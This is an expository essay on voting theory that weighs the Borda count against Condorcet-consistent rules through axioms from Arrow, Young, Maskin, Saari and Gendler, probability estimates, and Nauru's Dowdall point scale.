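H. Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick proved in 1978 that, under any rule that elects the Condorcet winner, two groups of voters can each elect X and yet elect Y when they vote together. Nine voters are enough for an example.

In the first district, two voters rank ABC, two BCA and two CAB. The three candidates are in symmetric positions, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, each by 4 to 2. Suppose the tie-break favours A. In the second district, two voters rank ACB and one ranks CAB, so A beats C by 2 to 1 and B by 3 to 0, and wins. In the two districts together, C beats both A and B by 5 to 4. Any rule that elects the Condorcet winner must therefore elect C, although A won both districts. If the tie-break favours B or C instead, relabelling the candidates in the second district produces the same problem. If the rule declares a three-way tie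 in the first district, A is still the only candidate to win in both.

The Borda count gives each candidate six points in the first district. A leads C by 5 to 4 in the second district and by 11 to 10 overall. Borda scores add up across districts, so a candidate who wins both districts must also win overall. This property is central to Young's axiomatic defence of the rule.

Recursive Borda rules lose the property even though they use the same scores. Goto and Nakada trace the failure to the rounds after the first elimination. The first district gives every candidate the same Borda score, so it doesn't affect the first elimination, which removes B. Once B is gone, that district's 4-to-2 majority for C over A decides the election. However, Goto and Nakada prove that under Baldwin's and Nanson's rules, a candidate whom both groups would eliminate in the first round is also eliminated in the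 first round when the groups vote together.

Brandt and colleagues used a computer search to find when the conflict arises. With three candidates, it affects every rule that elects the Condorcet winner once there are eight voters. Some versions of minimax avoid it when there are seven or fewer.

The other drawback is that voters can get a better result by not voting. Suppose eight people vote under Black's rule, three of them ACB, four BAC and one CBA. B beats A by 5 to 3 but ties with C, so there is no Condorcet winner, and A wins on Borda scores with 10 to B's 9 and C's 5. A ninth person then votes ABC. This ballot breaks the tie between B and C, and B now beats both rivals by 5 to 4, so the ninth voter's second choice wins instead of their favourite.

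This can't happen under the Borda count, because every ballot gives more points to the candidates it ranks higher. With three candidates, minimax can also avoid it if it breaks ties by a fixed order. In the example, it elects B whether or not the ninth voter turns up. Brandt and colleagues prove that, among rules whose result stays the same when every ballot is doubled, only those in the minimax family can avoid the problem and always elect the Condorcet winner.

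Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that, with four or more candidates, every rule that elects the Condorcet winner sometimes gives a voter a better result for not voting. His proof needed 25 voters, and later work reduced this to 12, the smallest possible number.

How much these drawbacks matter depends on what the election is for. A city would find it hard to explain why a candidate who carried every district lost, but just as hard to explain why B won when a majority preferred A. The theorems prove only that such profiles exist, not how often they arise. There are estimates of how often the Borda count fails to elect the Condorcet winner.

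### How often the two winners agree

In the 1970s, Gehrlein and Fishburn calculated how often positional scoring rules elect the Condorcet winner when there is one. They assumed that each voter independently picks one of the six rankings of three candidates, with all six equally likely. In a very large electorate, the Borda count then elects the Condorcet winner 90.1% of the time, and no other positional scoring rule does better. Plurality and antiplurality each elect the Condorcet winner 75.7% of the time.

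This assumption produces elections in which almost equal numbers of voters choose each ranking. Diss and Gori (2020), in *Majority properties of positional social preference correspondences*, describe a common alternative, in which every way of dividing the voters among the six rankings is equally likely. This makes lopsided elections much more frequent. Wilson and Pritchard (2012), in *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis*, calculate probabilities under this alternative as volumes. The possible divisions of a large electorate form a five-dimensional solid, and the probability of an event is the fraction of the solid's volume in which it happens.

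| Rule | Each voter picks at random | All divisions equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 75.7% | 88.1% |
| Borda | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| Antiplurality | 75.7% | 63.0% |

Under the second assumption, Borda's scale is no longer the best. The rate peaks at about 92.5% when second place is worth roughly 0.37 instead of ½. A likely reason is that in 56% of these elections, some candidate has more than half of the first places. Such a candidate is always the Condorcet winner and always wins under plurality, but can lose under the Borda count, so moving the scale a little towards plurality elects the Condorcet winner more often.

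So Borda's scale is the best for electing the Condorcet winner if voters choose rankings independently and at random, and a close second if all divisions are equally likely. Neither assumption describes real voters, who share information and opinions. The figures also leave out elections without a Condorcet winner, which are about 9% of elections under the first assumption and 6.25% under the second.

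Equal gaps have a firmer advantage when majorities are large. Diss and Gori ask how large a majority for X over Y has to be before X is certain to finish ahead of Y. If the distance from last place to first is 1 and the smallest gap is g, X gains at least g on Y from each ballot that favours X, and Y gains at most 1 on X from each of the others. X is therefore certain to finish ahead only when more than 1/(1 + g) of the voters prefer X. This threshold falls as g rises. With m candidates there are m − 1 gaps, so g reaches its maximum of 1/(m − 1) only when all the gaps are equal.

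The Borda count therefore has the lowest threshold of any positional scoring rule, (m − 1)/m. For three candidates this is two-thirds of the voters, compared with four-fifths on Nauru's scale, where the smallest gap is ¼. Under plurality the smallest gap is zero, so even a unanimous preference for X over Y can leave the two tied. This result holds without any assumption about merit or how voters choose their rankings. But it is a worst-case guarantee, and it doesn't cover a Condorcet winner like A on the 81 ballots, who leads B by a single vote.

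### When they must agree

Under some patterns of preference, the Borda and Condorcet winners are always the same. In *The Borda and Condorcet winners coincide for lexicographic preferences*, Moreno and Salmaso (2024) consider options made up of several yes-or-no features, with every possible combination on the ballot. All voters rank the features in the same order of importance, but they may disagree about whether each feature is desirable. Each voter compares two options by the most important feature on which the two differ.

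Suppose a three-member council votes on whether to build a park and a car park, and every member cares more about the park decision. Two members want the park, one opposes it, and all three want the car park. On every ballot, getting one's way on the park is worth two Borda points and on the car park one. Building both scores 7, the car park alone 5, the park alone 4 and neither 2. Building both is also the Condorcet winner.

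With k features, an option earns 2^(k−j) points from each voter who agrees with it on the j-th most important feature, so matching the majority on any feature always raises its score. The option that matches the majority on every feature therefore has the highest Borda score. It also wins every contest, because the most important feature on which two options differ decides how everyone votes between them. If some features are tied, several options may share first place under both rules.

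The agreement covers only first and last place. In the example, the car park alone has a higher Borda score than the park alone, but two of the three members prefer the park alone. The theorem also requires every combination to be available, which suits a package of proposals better than a list of candidates for office.

The more familiar restriction to single-peaked preferences does not ensure that the Borda count elects the Condorcet winner. Preferences are single-peaked if the candidates can be placed on a line, such as from left to right, so that each voter likes candidates less the further they are from the voter's favourite in either direction. With an odd number of voters, this guarantees that a Condorcet winner exists. But the 13 ABC and eight BCA ballots are single-peaked on the line A, B, C, and there A beats both rivals while the Borda count elects B. Moreno and Salmaso cite a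 2019 paper by Dolors Berga and colleagues, who found that whether a scoring rule can always elect the Condorcet winner under single-peaked preferences depends on the numbers of candidates and voters.

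## Axioms for and against equal gaps, 1951–2025

Single-peaked preferences rule out majority cycles when the number of voters is odd, but a voting rule can't make voters hold such preferences. In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), the economist Kenneth Arrow (1921–2017) asked what a rule can achieve if voters may cast any ballots they like. He changed how people argue about voting rules by writing down general requirements, or axioms, and working out whether any rule could meet them, instead of looking for awkward profiles. Critics and defenders of the Borda count have both used this method since.

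### Arrow's independence condition

Arrow considered rules that turn a profile into a social ranking of all the candidates, possibly with ties. He set four conditions.

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible profile.
- The Pareto principle: if every voter ranks A above B, society does too.
- Non-dictatorship: no single voter's preferences always decide the social ranking.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: society's order of A and B depends only on how each voter orders those two.

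Arrow proved that no rule meets all four conditions when there are three or more candidates. The economist Eric Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, notes that virtually every rule in use satisfies the first three, so these rules fail the fourth, independence. Independence requires a rule to decide each pair of candidates separately, and the results may not fit together into a ranking. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) presents the theorem this way.

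A simpler version of the theorem needs only three voters. It replaces the ban on dictators with a stronger demand, that the rule treat all voters alike and all candidates alike. If the voters cast ABC, BCA and CAB, then A leads B, B leads C and C leads A, each by 2 to 1, so all three contests must have the same result. The social ranking would be circular whether a 2-to-1 lead put a candidate ahead or behind. Such a lead must therefore count as a tie.

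Now suppose the three voters cast ABC, BAC and ACB. A leads B and B leads C, each by 2 to 1. If a 2-to-1 lead counts as a tie, A ties with B and B ties with C, so A must tie with C. But every voter ranks A above C, so the Pareto principle puts A ahead. A 2-to-1 lead therefore cannot consistently count as a win, a loss or a tie. Arrow's theorem is stronger because it excludes only dictators.

The Borda count meets the first three conditions but fails independence. The ballots ABC and ACB both place A above B, so a rule that satisfies independence must treat them identically when it compares A with B. The Borda count gives A a larger lead over B on ACB. C's position is the only hint in a ranking of how strongly the voter prefers A to B, and a rule that satisfies independence cannot use it.

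Arrow had already excluded utilities from his framework. Maskin defends that exclusion by pointing out that offering people a choice between A and B shows which they prefer, but that no comparable experiment measures how strongly they prefer it. Independence also excludes any indirect evidence of that strength that the ballots contain.

### Two profiles and two readings

Maskin illustrates the issue with two profiles. The candidates are x, y and z, and first, second and third place are worth 3, 2 and 1 points.

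| Profile | 45% of voters | 55% of voters | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | xzy | yxz | 245 | 210 | 145 |
| Second | xyz | yxz | 245 | 255 | 100 |

The winner is x in the first profile and y in the second. The only difference is that 45% of the voters have moved z from second place to third, without changing the order in which they rank x and y.

A critic who accepts independence will regard this as a fault, because z has no chance in either election, yet its position decides whether x or y wins. The result in the first profile is especially hard to defend, because y loses despite being the first choice of 55% of the voters.

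Maskin reads the same ballots as evidence of how strongly voters prefer one candidate to another. In the first profile, x's supporters put another candidate between x and y, which suggests they would be much less happy with y. The other 55% rank x immediately below y, so they may not lose much if x wins. If merits are evenly spread, as Laplace assumed, x has the higher expected total. The philosopher Michael Dummett called the Borda count "a rough means of weighting preferences" (quoted in Risse, 2005, *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet*). He thought the measure became less crude as the number of options grew, and that changing the options was therefore bound to affect the result.

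However, the Borda count relies heavily on this evidence. As Borda's own calculation implied, a candidate who is the first choice of nearly two-thirds of the voters can lose. The evidence also has other possible explanations. Some of the xzy voters may think all three candidates are about equally good, and others may have buried y. Apart from the candidates' names, Maskin's profiles have the same form as the pair that illustrated Daunou's complaint about burying, in which eight voters switched from BAC to BCA.

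The reversal does not depend on equal gaps. On the scale 1, s, 0, x wins the first profile whenever s is above 2/11, and y wins the second whenever s is below 1. The order therefore also reverses on Nauru's scale, where s is ¼. Plurality elects y in both profiles, but it violates independence on others. Every positional scoring rule violates Arrow's independence condition, so the condition gives no reason to prefer one set of gaps to another.

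### Young's two steps to the Borda count

In papers from 1974 and 1975, H. Peyton Young looked for conditions that only certain voting rules satisfy. His central condition, consistency, requires that if two separate groups of voters elect any candidates in common, the two groups voting together must elect exactly those common candidates.

In 1975, Young gave a geometric proof that a consistent voting rule must award points by rank if it also treats all voters alike, treats all candidates alike, and is continuous. Continuity means that enough copies of one group of ballots outweigh any fixed second group.

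1. Describe a profile by how many voters cast each possible ranking, and treat these numbers as the coordinates of a point.
2. If A wins in two profiles, A must also win when the two groups of voters combine. The profiles that A wins therefore form a region with no dents in it.
3. The same is true of every other candidate, so the boundaries between the regions have to be flat.
4. A flat boundary corresponds to a weighted sum of ballots. Each ballot adds a fixed amount to A's lead over B, and the winner is the candidate with the largest total.

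These steps do not determine the size of the gaps between ranks. Plurality, antiplurality and Nauru's scale are all consistent, because their totals add up across groups as Borda scores do.

A second condition, which Young used in 1974 and called cancellation, also implies equal gaps. It requires all the candidates to tie whenever every pairwise contest is a tie. Suppose there are three candidates, and first, second and third place score 1, s and 0. The two ballots ABC and CBA make every pairwise contest a tie. A and C each score 1 and B scores 2s, so all three tie only if s is ½.

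With four candidates, requiring opposite ballots to cancel does not guarantee equal gaps. The scale 1, 0.7, 0.3, 0 gives every candidate one point from ABCD and DCBA together, although its middle gap is larger than the others. On the ballots BACD, CABD, DABC and DCBA, every pairwise contest is tied at 2 to 2, so each candidate should receive a quarter of all the points. If the places are worth w₁, w₂, w₃ and w₄, that quarter is w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄.

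- A has three second places and a last place, for 3w₂ + w₄. This is a quarter of the points only if w₂ is halfway between w₁ and w₃.
- B has a first place and three third places, for w₁ + 3w₃. This is a quarter only if w₃ is halfway between w₂ and w₄.

All three gaps must therefore be equal. The scale 1, 0.7, 0.3, 0 fails the test because it gives A 2.1 points and B 1.9.

Young completed the theorem by requiring that a lone voter's favourite win. This excludes the rule under which all candidates always tie and the rule that elects the candidate with the lowest Borda score.

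### Do consistency and cancellation stand on their own?

Young's two main conditions exclude different rivals to the Borda count. The usual Condorcet rules satisfy cancellation, because they provide no basis for choosing a winner when every pairwise contest is tied, but they violate consistency, as the two-district example showed. Plurality satisfies consistency but violates cancellation.

Consistency is appealing whatever one's view about ranks, since a candidate who carries every district ought to carry the country. But it can't settle the argument with Condorcet, because it can also be applied to rules that select complete rankings instead of winners. In 1978 Young and Arthur Levenglick proved that Kemeny's rule satisfies this version of consistency, and is essentially the only neutral rule that does so while respecting pairwise majorities.

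The cancellation axiom introduces the equal gaps, and it is much less neutral than it looks. If points stand for merit, declaring a three-way tie on the ballots ABC and CBA assumes that B is worth ½ on average, which is what Borda needed to prove. Someone who values compromise candidates would elect B, and someone who thinks second choices are worth little would prefer A or C.

Cancellation has a better justification if only pairwise votes should count. Then two voters who disagree about every pair produce a tie in every pair, so there is no reason to elect one candidate over another. This view corresponds to the second reading of Borda's points, as a count of rivals beaten.

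In *A further characterization of Borda ranking method* (1981), Nitzan and Rubinstein proved that neutrality between candidates, monotonicity (extra support never hurts a candidate), consistency and cancellation together give the Borda count even if individual voters have cyclic preferences. A voter who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no first place, no last place and no gaps between ranks, so one can only count how many rivals each candidate beats. One can therefore derive Borda's totals without assuming anything about the distance between ranks, provided one accepts that all pairwise preferences count equally and should be added together.

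### Swapping neighbours on two ballots

Consistency compares electorates of different sizes, so it matters little to a committee whose membership never changes. Kelly and Qi (2018), in *Balancedness of Social Choice Correspondences*, found a condition that works with a fixed number of voters. Suppose one voter ranks X immediately above Y and another ranks Y immediately above X. A rule is balanced if the winners never change when both voters swap the two candidates.

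The swaps may take place at different positions on the two ballots, so raising X past Y at the bottom of one ballot must exactly offset lowering X past Y at the top of another. Among positional scoring rules, this nearly always requires equal gaps between ranks. The proof for three candidates needs only four voters.

1. Two voters cast XYZ and two cast ZYX. X and Z score 2 each, and Y scores 4s.
2. Pair each XYZ voter with a ZYX voter, and let both members of each pair swap X and Y. The ballots become two YXZ and two ZXY, so Y and Z score 2 each, and X scores 4s.
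3. If s is above ½, Y wins alone before the swaps and X wins alone after them. If s is below ½, X and Z win before, and Y and Z win after. The winners stay the same only if s is exactly ½.

Kelly and Qi extend the result to any number of candidates and any larger number of voters. With three voters, it also holds for four or more candidates but fails for three. Their counterexample is equivalent to awarding 2.1, 1.1 and 0 points for first, second and third place, which makes the lower gap slightly larger than the upper one. This scale and the Borda count are both balanced, but they give different results on the ballots XYZ, XYZ and YZX. The Borda count ties X and Y, while this scale elects Y by 4.3 points to 4.2.

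The exception arises because the unequal gaps cannot change the winner. A pair of swaps changes the totals only when one is at the top of a ballot and the other is at the bottom, as on XYZ and ZYX. Those two ballots give X and Z 2.1 points each and Y 2.2. Swapping X and Y on both moves the extra 0.1 from Y to X. The third voter's favourite leads by at least a full point on that voter's ballot, so it wins either way. With a fourth voter, two such pairs of ballots can cancel out except for the extra tenths, which then decide the result.

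Kelly and Qi call balancedness a natural equity condition, and it is fair in one sense, since it gives two voters' changes of mind equal weight. But among scoring rules, it comes close to assuming equal gaps. Anyone who thinks the choice between first and second place matters more than the one between second and third will deny that the two swaps offset each other.

As with cancellation, pairwise counting provides a separate reason to accept balancedness. The two swaps leave every pairwise total unchanged, so any rule that uses only those totals, such as Copeland's rule, is balanced. Balancedness therefore gives a supporter of Condorcet no reason to adopt the Borda count.

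### Saari's cancelling ballots

To argue against Condorcet's supporters, Saari proposed removing sets of ballots that he regards as ties. In his two-candidate example, Sally has 45 supporters and Bill has 40. Pairing each of Bill's supporters with one of Sally's and removing the pairs leaves five of Sally's supporters, so she wins. Saari wanted to do the same with three or more candidates, and identified two kinds of tie.

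The first kind consists of two opposite ballots, such as ABC and CBA. The second is a cyclic triple, such as ABC, BCA and CAB. Each candidate in the triple comes first once, second once and third once, so Saari argued that the triple gives nobody an advantage and that removing it shouldn't affect the result.

Condorcet's 81 ballots contain ten triples of the form ABC, BCA and CAB, and one of the form ACB, CBA and BAC. Removing all eleven triples leaves 48 ballots, 20 for ABC and 28 for BAC. All 48 rank C last, so B beats A by 28 to 20. On this account, A's original majority of 41 to 40 came entirely from ballots that should have cancelled out, and Borda was right to elect B.

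A cyclic triple gives each candidate 1 + s points, so it is a tie under every positional scoring rule. Cancelling triples is thus an argument for points in general over pairwise majorities, and B wins the 81-voter election under every scale with a gap between first and second place. Opposite ballots give A and C one point each and B 2s points, so they cancel only if s = 1/2, which makes the gaps equal when there are three candidates. With four candidates, the two kinds of cancellation don't force equal gaps, because both also produce ties under the scale 1, 0.7, 0.3, 0.

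In *Connecting Arrow's Theorem, Voting Theory, and the Traveling Salesperson Problem*, Saari (2022) applies the same idea to margins of victory instead of ballots. He calls a set of margins strongly transitive if A's lead over B plus B's lead over C always equals A's lead over C, as it would if each margin were the difference between two candidates' scores. Any set of margins splits in exactly one way into a strongly transitive part and a cyclic part. The margins from the 81 ballots split as follows.

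| Contest | Actual margin | Strongly transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | −5⅓ | 6⅓ |
| B over C | 57 | 50⅔ | 6⅓ |
| C over A | −39 | −45⅓ | 6⅓ |

The middle column puts B ahead of A. Each entry is a third of the difference between two candidates' centred Borda scores (40 for A, 56 for B and −96 for C), so the column always ranks the candidates in Borda order. B leads by 5⅓ rather than eight because the 48 remaining ballots still have a small cyclic part. Of all strongly transitive margins, these have the smallest sum of squared differences from the actual margins. Saari concludes that the Borda outcome "most accurately reflects the voter preferences".

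He also uses the split to reinterpret Arrow's theorem. The impossibility comes from the cyclic part alone, and when that part is zero, both the Borda count and pairwise majorities satisfy Arrow's conditions. In his view, violating independence means only that a rule doesn't break down into separate comparisons of pairs, not that the rule is defective.

The geometry is correct, but which outcome is "closest" depends on how one measures distance. Kemeny's rule also chooses the closest outcome, but it measures distance by counting the voters' pairwise preferences that an outcome contradicts. On the 81 ballots, it elects A. Saari objects that the rule leaves some of the cyclic part in place, which is a fault only if the cyclic part is noise.

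### Risse's reply

The philosopher Mathias Risse accepts that opposite ballots cancel out, although he mentions the possible objection that two voters with opposite rankings might be good evidence for the candidate in the middle. He denies that triples cancel out. A triple such as ABC, BCA and CAB contains two votes for A over B and only one for B over A, so removing it is not neutral between A and B for anyone who counts pairwise votes. On the 81 ballots, removing the eleven triples takes away 21 of A's votes against B and only 12 of B's votes against A, turning A's one-vote lead into an eight-vote lead for B.

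Risse proposes a different test of neutrality, under which one may remove a set of ballots if it splits evenly on every pair of candidates. Kemeny's rule and the Borda count both pass this test, so both let opposite ballots cancel out. They disagree only about cyclic triples. To justify removing those as well, Saari has to claim that the purpose of an election is to measure how high each candidate stands on the ballots. This is Borda's aim, but someone who wants the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise votes has no reason to accept that claim.

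Saari calls the triple a tie because all three candidates are in the same position, so none deserves to win. But the six possible rankings are not tied, since ABC, BCA and CAB each agree with five of the nine pairwise preferences in the triple, while the other three each agree with only four. Under Kemeny's rule, the triple is therefore evidence about which ranking is best, and removing it discards that evidence.

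Saari also argued that pairwise counting ignores voters' rationality. Three voters who rank the candidates ABC, BCA and CAB produce the same pairwise totals as one who votes ABC, one who votes CBA, and one who irrationally prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In the second group, the first two voters cancel out, so the irrational voter decides the outcome. By Saari's calculation, 80% of the profiles with these totals support a cyclic outcome, so he concluded that majority voting serves the wishes of cyclic voters who don't exist. Risse replies that the Borda count itself requires voters to submit rankings, so Condorcet's supporters may assume rational voters too. Borda scores are sums of the same pairwise totals, so they can't distinguish the two groups either, and produce a three-way tie for both.

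Risse thinks that both methods are reasonable, and that each side is wrong to condemn the other's rule for violating an axiom that looks compelling only from its own point of view. This is a fair description of the argument about triples. But anyone who rejects Saari's cancellation, as Condorcet's supporters do, has to accept that a district in which no candidate has an advantage can change the winner when it is added to another district. In the earlier example, the first district consisted of two cyclic triples, and adding it to the second changed the winner from A to C.

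### Maskin's weaker independence condition

Maskin returned to Arrow's framework and relaxed its independence condition. Under his modified condition, society's order of A and B may depend on how each voter orders them and how many other candidates the voter ranks between them, but not on who those candidates are or on what the voter ranks above or below the pair.

In his first pair of profiles, 45% of the voters moved z out from between x and y, so the modified condition allows the result to change. The condition still rules out plurality, as Maskin shows with three Republicans from the 2016 American presidential primaries. Suppose 40% of voters rank Trump, Kasich, Rubio; 25% rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump; and 35% rank Kasich, Trump, Rubio. Trump wins under plurality, although 60% prefer Kasich to him. If the 25% moved Rubio from first place to last, Kasich would win. Rubio is never ranked between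 the other two, so the modified condition doesn't allow the winner to change. The Borda count puts Kasich 20 points ahead of Trump before and after the move, with one point per rank for each percent of voters.

By Maskin's theorem, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in February 2025, the Borda count is the only continuous rule that meets six conditions. Two are the modified condition and Arrow's unrestricted domain. Three more extend the conditions Kenneth May used in 1952 to characterise majority rule for two candidates: equal treatment of voters, equal treatment of candidates, and positive responsiveness. Positive responsiveness means that rising on a ballot never hurts a candidate and breaks a tie in their favour.

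The sixth is ranking consistency. If several groups of voters separately produce the same social ranking, without ties, then the top candidate must also come first when the groups vote together. This is much weaker than Young's consistency. Instant runoff, Copeland's rule, Kemeny's rule and Baldwin's rule all satisfy it.

Maskin lists what becomes possible if one drops a single condition.

| Condition dropped | A rule that meets all the others |
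|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | Pairwise majority |
| Modified independence | Instant runoff |
| Equal treatment of voters | A Borda count in which some voters have more weight |
| Equal treatment of candidates | A Borda count with bonus points for one candidate |
| Positive responsiveness | A permanent tie between all candidates |
| Ranking consistency | Gendler's rule for three candidates |
| Continuity | The Borda count, altered on a few tied profiles |

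Part of the proof reveals where the equal gaps come from.

1. Let a third of the voters cast ABC, a third BCA and a third CAB. A and B must tie. If A were ahead of B, equal treatment would put B ahead of C and C ahead of A, which is a cycle.
2. On ABC and CAB, A is immediately above B. The modified condition makes these two ballots interchangeable when one compares A with B.
3. A and B therefore tie whenever two-thirds of the voters cast any mixture of ABC and CAB, and the other third cast BCA. One voter who ranks B two places above A balances two voters who rank A one place above B.
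4. By positive responsiveness, A is ahead if more than two-thirds rank A above B, and behind if fewer do. For these three ballots, that is exactly the Borda result.

Borda assumed that the two gaps in an elector's ranking of three candidates were equal. The second step of this proof makes them equal by requiring A's one-place lead over B to count the same at the top of the ballot as at the bottom. The symmetry of the cyclic triple then makes a two-place lead worth twice a one-place lead.

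Maskin extends the argument to other profiles by splitting them into parts. Suppose three voters cast ACB, five BCA, two ABC and two CAB. A and B both have 12 Borda points, but no symmetry in the profile as a whole makes them tie. Maskin's method splits the profile into three pairs of ACB and BCA and two triples of ABC, BCA and CAB, and A and B tie in each part. Ranking consistency and continuity then ensure that they tie overall. Ranking consistency applies only to strict rankings, so Maskin first alters each part slightly to break its ties, combines the altered parts, and lets the alterations shrink to zero.

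### Gendler's rule and the fourth candidate

In an earlier draft, *Arrow's Theorem, May's Axioms, and Borda's Rule* (2022), Maskin acknowledges that a previous version of the proof had used ranking consistency without stating it. The mathematician Gabriel Gendler then constructed a rule that meets all the other conditions, proving that the theorem fails without ranking consistency.

Maskin gives Gendler's rule as a formula, which can be read as sorting the six possible ballots into two families, with ABC, BCA and CAB in one and ACB, CBA and BAC in the other. The rule calculates Borda scores separately for each family, multiplies each family's scores by the sum of 6 and that family's share of the voters, and adds the results. Ballots in the larger family therefore count slightly more.

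Suppose four voters cast ACB, two BAC and three BCA. A and B tie under the Borda count with 10 points each. The three BCA ballots put B six points ahead of A, and the other six ballots put A ahead by the same margin. Gendler's rule multiplies B's lead by 6⅓ and A's by 6⅔, so A wins.

The rule treats voters equally, since any voter whose ballot is in the larger family gets the extra weight. It also satisfies the modified condition, because there are only three candidates. A ballot with A immediately above B must be ABC or CAB, which are both in the first family, and a ballot with A two places above B must be ACB, which is in the second. The relative positions of A and B on each ballot are therefore enough to determine the size of both families. The rule fails ranking consistency because merging two groups of voters can change the families' shares, and so their weights.

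Nobody would propose this rule for an election, but there are others like it. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) constructs three-candidate rules that are far from the Borda count and still meet the modified condition, equal treatment, positive responsiveness and the Pareto principle. They exist for infinite electorates and for large enough finite ones.

The loophole doesn't exist with four or more candidates. In *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda*, Gendler (2025) proves that when the number of voters is finite, only three rules satisfy unrestricted domain, the modified condition and equal treatment of voters and candidates: the Borda count, its exact reverse and a permanent tie. Of these, only the Borda count satisfies the Pareto principle. The theorem doesn't assume ranking consistency, continuity or positive responsiveness. With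 infinitely many voters, the theorem also requires measurability, a technical condition that excludes some pathological rules and follows from either the Pareto principle or positive responsiveness.

Gendler's second result is the stronger argument for Borda's scale because it covers elections of any finite size and its conditions, apart from the modified one, are very mild. But the argument then depends almost entirely on the modified condition.

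### Above the pair or below it

For positional scoring rules, one example is enough to derive equal gaps from the modified condition. Suppose first place scores 1, second place s and last place 0, and two voters cast ABC and BAC, so that A and B tie. The first voter then moves C from last to first, voting CAB. No candidate stands between A and B on either ballot, before or after the change, so A and B must still tie. A now scores 2s and B scores 1, so they tie only if s is ½.

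One of Maskin's two reasons for accepting the condition is that it prevents spoilers, candidates who change the result between two others. But he defines a spoiler narrowly, as a candidate who changes the result by moving from the bottom of all ballots to the top of some. In his own pair of profiles, y wins when z is last on every ballot, which Maskin treats as equivalent to z not running, and x wins when 45% of the voters put z second. Many people would call z a spoiler, but the modified condition allows z to change the result in this way.

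His other reason is that the condition lets a rule use all the information a ranking gives about strength of preference. If an observer cannot tell the candidates apart in advance, a voter's utilities for x and y are further apart on average when z lies between them, because x and y then have the highest and lowest of the three utilities rather than two neighbouring ones. This is true of any distribution of utilities, so the argument is more general than Laplace's.

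However, it shows only that two steps are larger than one, not that the steps are equal. Maskin himself notes that, without knowing more about the distribution, the observer can't say whether x and y are further apart when z is above both or when z is below both. The modified condition still requires a rule to treat the two cases the same. Borda had reasoned similarly in 1784, treating the gaps as equal because he had no grounds for thinking one larger than another.

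An observer who does know the distribution may disagree. If utilities follow the exponential distribution, x and y are on average twice as far apart when z is below both as when z is above both. The scale that maximizes expected welfare then makes second place worth ⅓, and it violates the modified condition.

Maskin answers that a society often adopts a voting rule before it knows what it will use the rule to decide, so it can't adjust the gaps to a particular distribution. This is a good reason for equal gaps in a constitution, which has to work for elections nobody can foresee, but a weaker one for Laplace's tribunal, which always votes on the same kind of question.

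## Other point scales and graded ballots, from 1971 to 2026

A society that knows what its votes will be about can choose a point scale that suits its elections instead of assuming equal gaps between ranks, or it can let voters indicate the size of the gaps on their ballots.

### Nauru's fractions

Nauru inherited an Australian system in which officials eliminate the weakest candidates one at a time and pass their ballots to the next candidate each voter ranked. *Social Choice in the South Seas* (Reilly, 2002) traces its replacement to Desmond Dowdall, the Secretary for Justice, who persuaded the cabinet to adopt a system that was simpler to count. The government published the new regulations on 22 January 1971, and Nauruans voted under them the next day. It is unclear whether Dowdall had read about Borda.

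In October 2025, Nauruans elected 19 members of parliament from eight constituencies using the Dowdall system, which gives 1 point to a voter's first choice, ½ to the second, ⅓ to the third and so on. Each constituency has at least two seats, which go to the candidates with the highest totals. With five candidates, the points are 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and ⅕, so the gaps between successive ranks are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and 1/20.

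| Place | Points | Gap to the next place | Value if first is 1 and last is 0 | Borda value on the same scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 1/2 | 1/6 | 3/8 | 3/4 |
| Third | 1/3 | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Fourth | 1/4 | 1/20 | 1/16 | 1/4 |
| Fifth | 1/5 | – | 0 | 0 |

The first gap is three times the second and ten times the last. Each number in the fourth column is the Borda value divided by the place number. Dividing Borda points this way gives the same result as Nauru's scale for any number of candidates. With m candidates, place k earns m − k Borda points. Dividing by k gives m/k − 1, which is Nauru's 1/k multiplied by m and reduced by 1, and neither operation affects the result.

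Reilly observes that one first place is worth two second places or three third places. This understates the advantage of a first place, because even a last place earns something. If the last-place score is subtracted from each of the others, a first place in a five-candidate race is worth 2⅔ second places or six third places.

The Borda count and the Dowdall system can produce different winners with only three voters. If two vote ABCDE and the third votes BCDEA, B wins the Borda count by 10 points to 8, but A wins under Dowdall by 2.2 to 2. If three voters vote ABCDE and two vote BCDEA, B wins under both rules, with a Dowdall score of 3.5 against 3.4, so even Nauru's scale can put another candidate ahead of the majority's favourite. A candidate with two-thirds of the first places always wins under Dowdall, because a second place is worth less than half a first, measured from the points for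 last place, however many candidates stand. The Borda count does not guarantee this when there are four or more candidates.

The political scientists Jon Fraenkel and Bernard Grofman compared Nauru's point scale with Borda's in 2014. Their simulations indicate that about 30% of Nauru's elections would have a different outcome under Borda's points, although in constituencies with several seats this may mean that only one seat changes hands.

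Dowdall's scale partly answers a common complaint about preferential voting, which Reilly illustrates with Winston Churchill's gibe that the alternative vote let "the most worthless votes given to the most worthless candidates" decide elections. If voters think hard about their first choice and fill in the rest carelessly, the lower places should count for less. But nobody derived the fractions from evidence about Nauruan voters, and Reilly considers the assumption behind them in some ways just as arbitrary as Borda's. The fractions fall even more steeply than the scale that suits exponentially distributed utilities, on which the first gap is twice the second.

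### Ballots with one name

Nauru's Electoral Act of 2016, reproduced in International IDEA's *Electoral system for national legislature*, requires voters to number every candidate, so they can't change the gaps by leaving some out. The Act also favours high places when candidates tie for a seat. Officials subtract the points each tied candidate earned from last places and keep the one with the most points left. If they are still tied, officials do the same with second-last places and continue upwards, drawing lots only if the candidates' votes are identical in every respect.

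In Slovenia's two minority constituencies, only about 42% of voters rank a second candidate, according to Fraenkel and Grofman. The rest in effect cast plurality votes, since a ballot with one name treats all the other candidates alike. Each minority contains two or three rival groups, and the Borda count was supposed to favour a representative whom all of them could accept. Single-name ballots undermine that purpose because they don't show which other candidates the voter would accept.

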